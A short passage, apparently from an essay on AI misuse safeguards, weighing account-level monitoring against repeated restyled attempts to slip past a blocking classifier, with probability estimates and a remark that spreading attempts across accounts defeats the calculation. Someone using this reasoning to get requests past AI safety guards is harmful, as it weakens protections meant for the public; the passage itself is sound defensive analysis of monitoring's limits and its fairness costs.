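Companies that run their own AI models can make up for some of this by monitoring accounts over time. If a guard has an independent 95% chance of blocking each restyled attempt, a person who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. But their account will also have about 19 blocked requests on record, which are easy to notice. This calculation applies only if the person keeps to one account, and neither of Anthropic's papers measures how many attackers such monitoring catches. Monitoring also counts the guard's false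 flags, so a person whose dialect or profession draws twice as many would reach any fixed limit in half the time.
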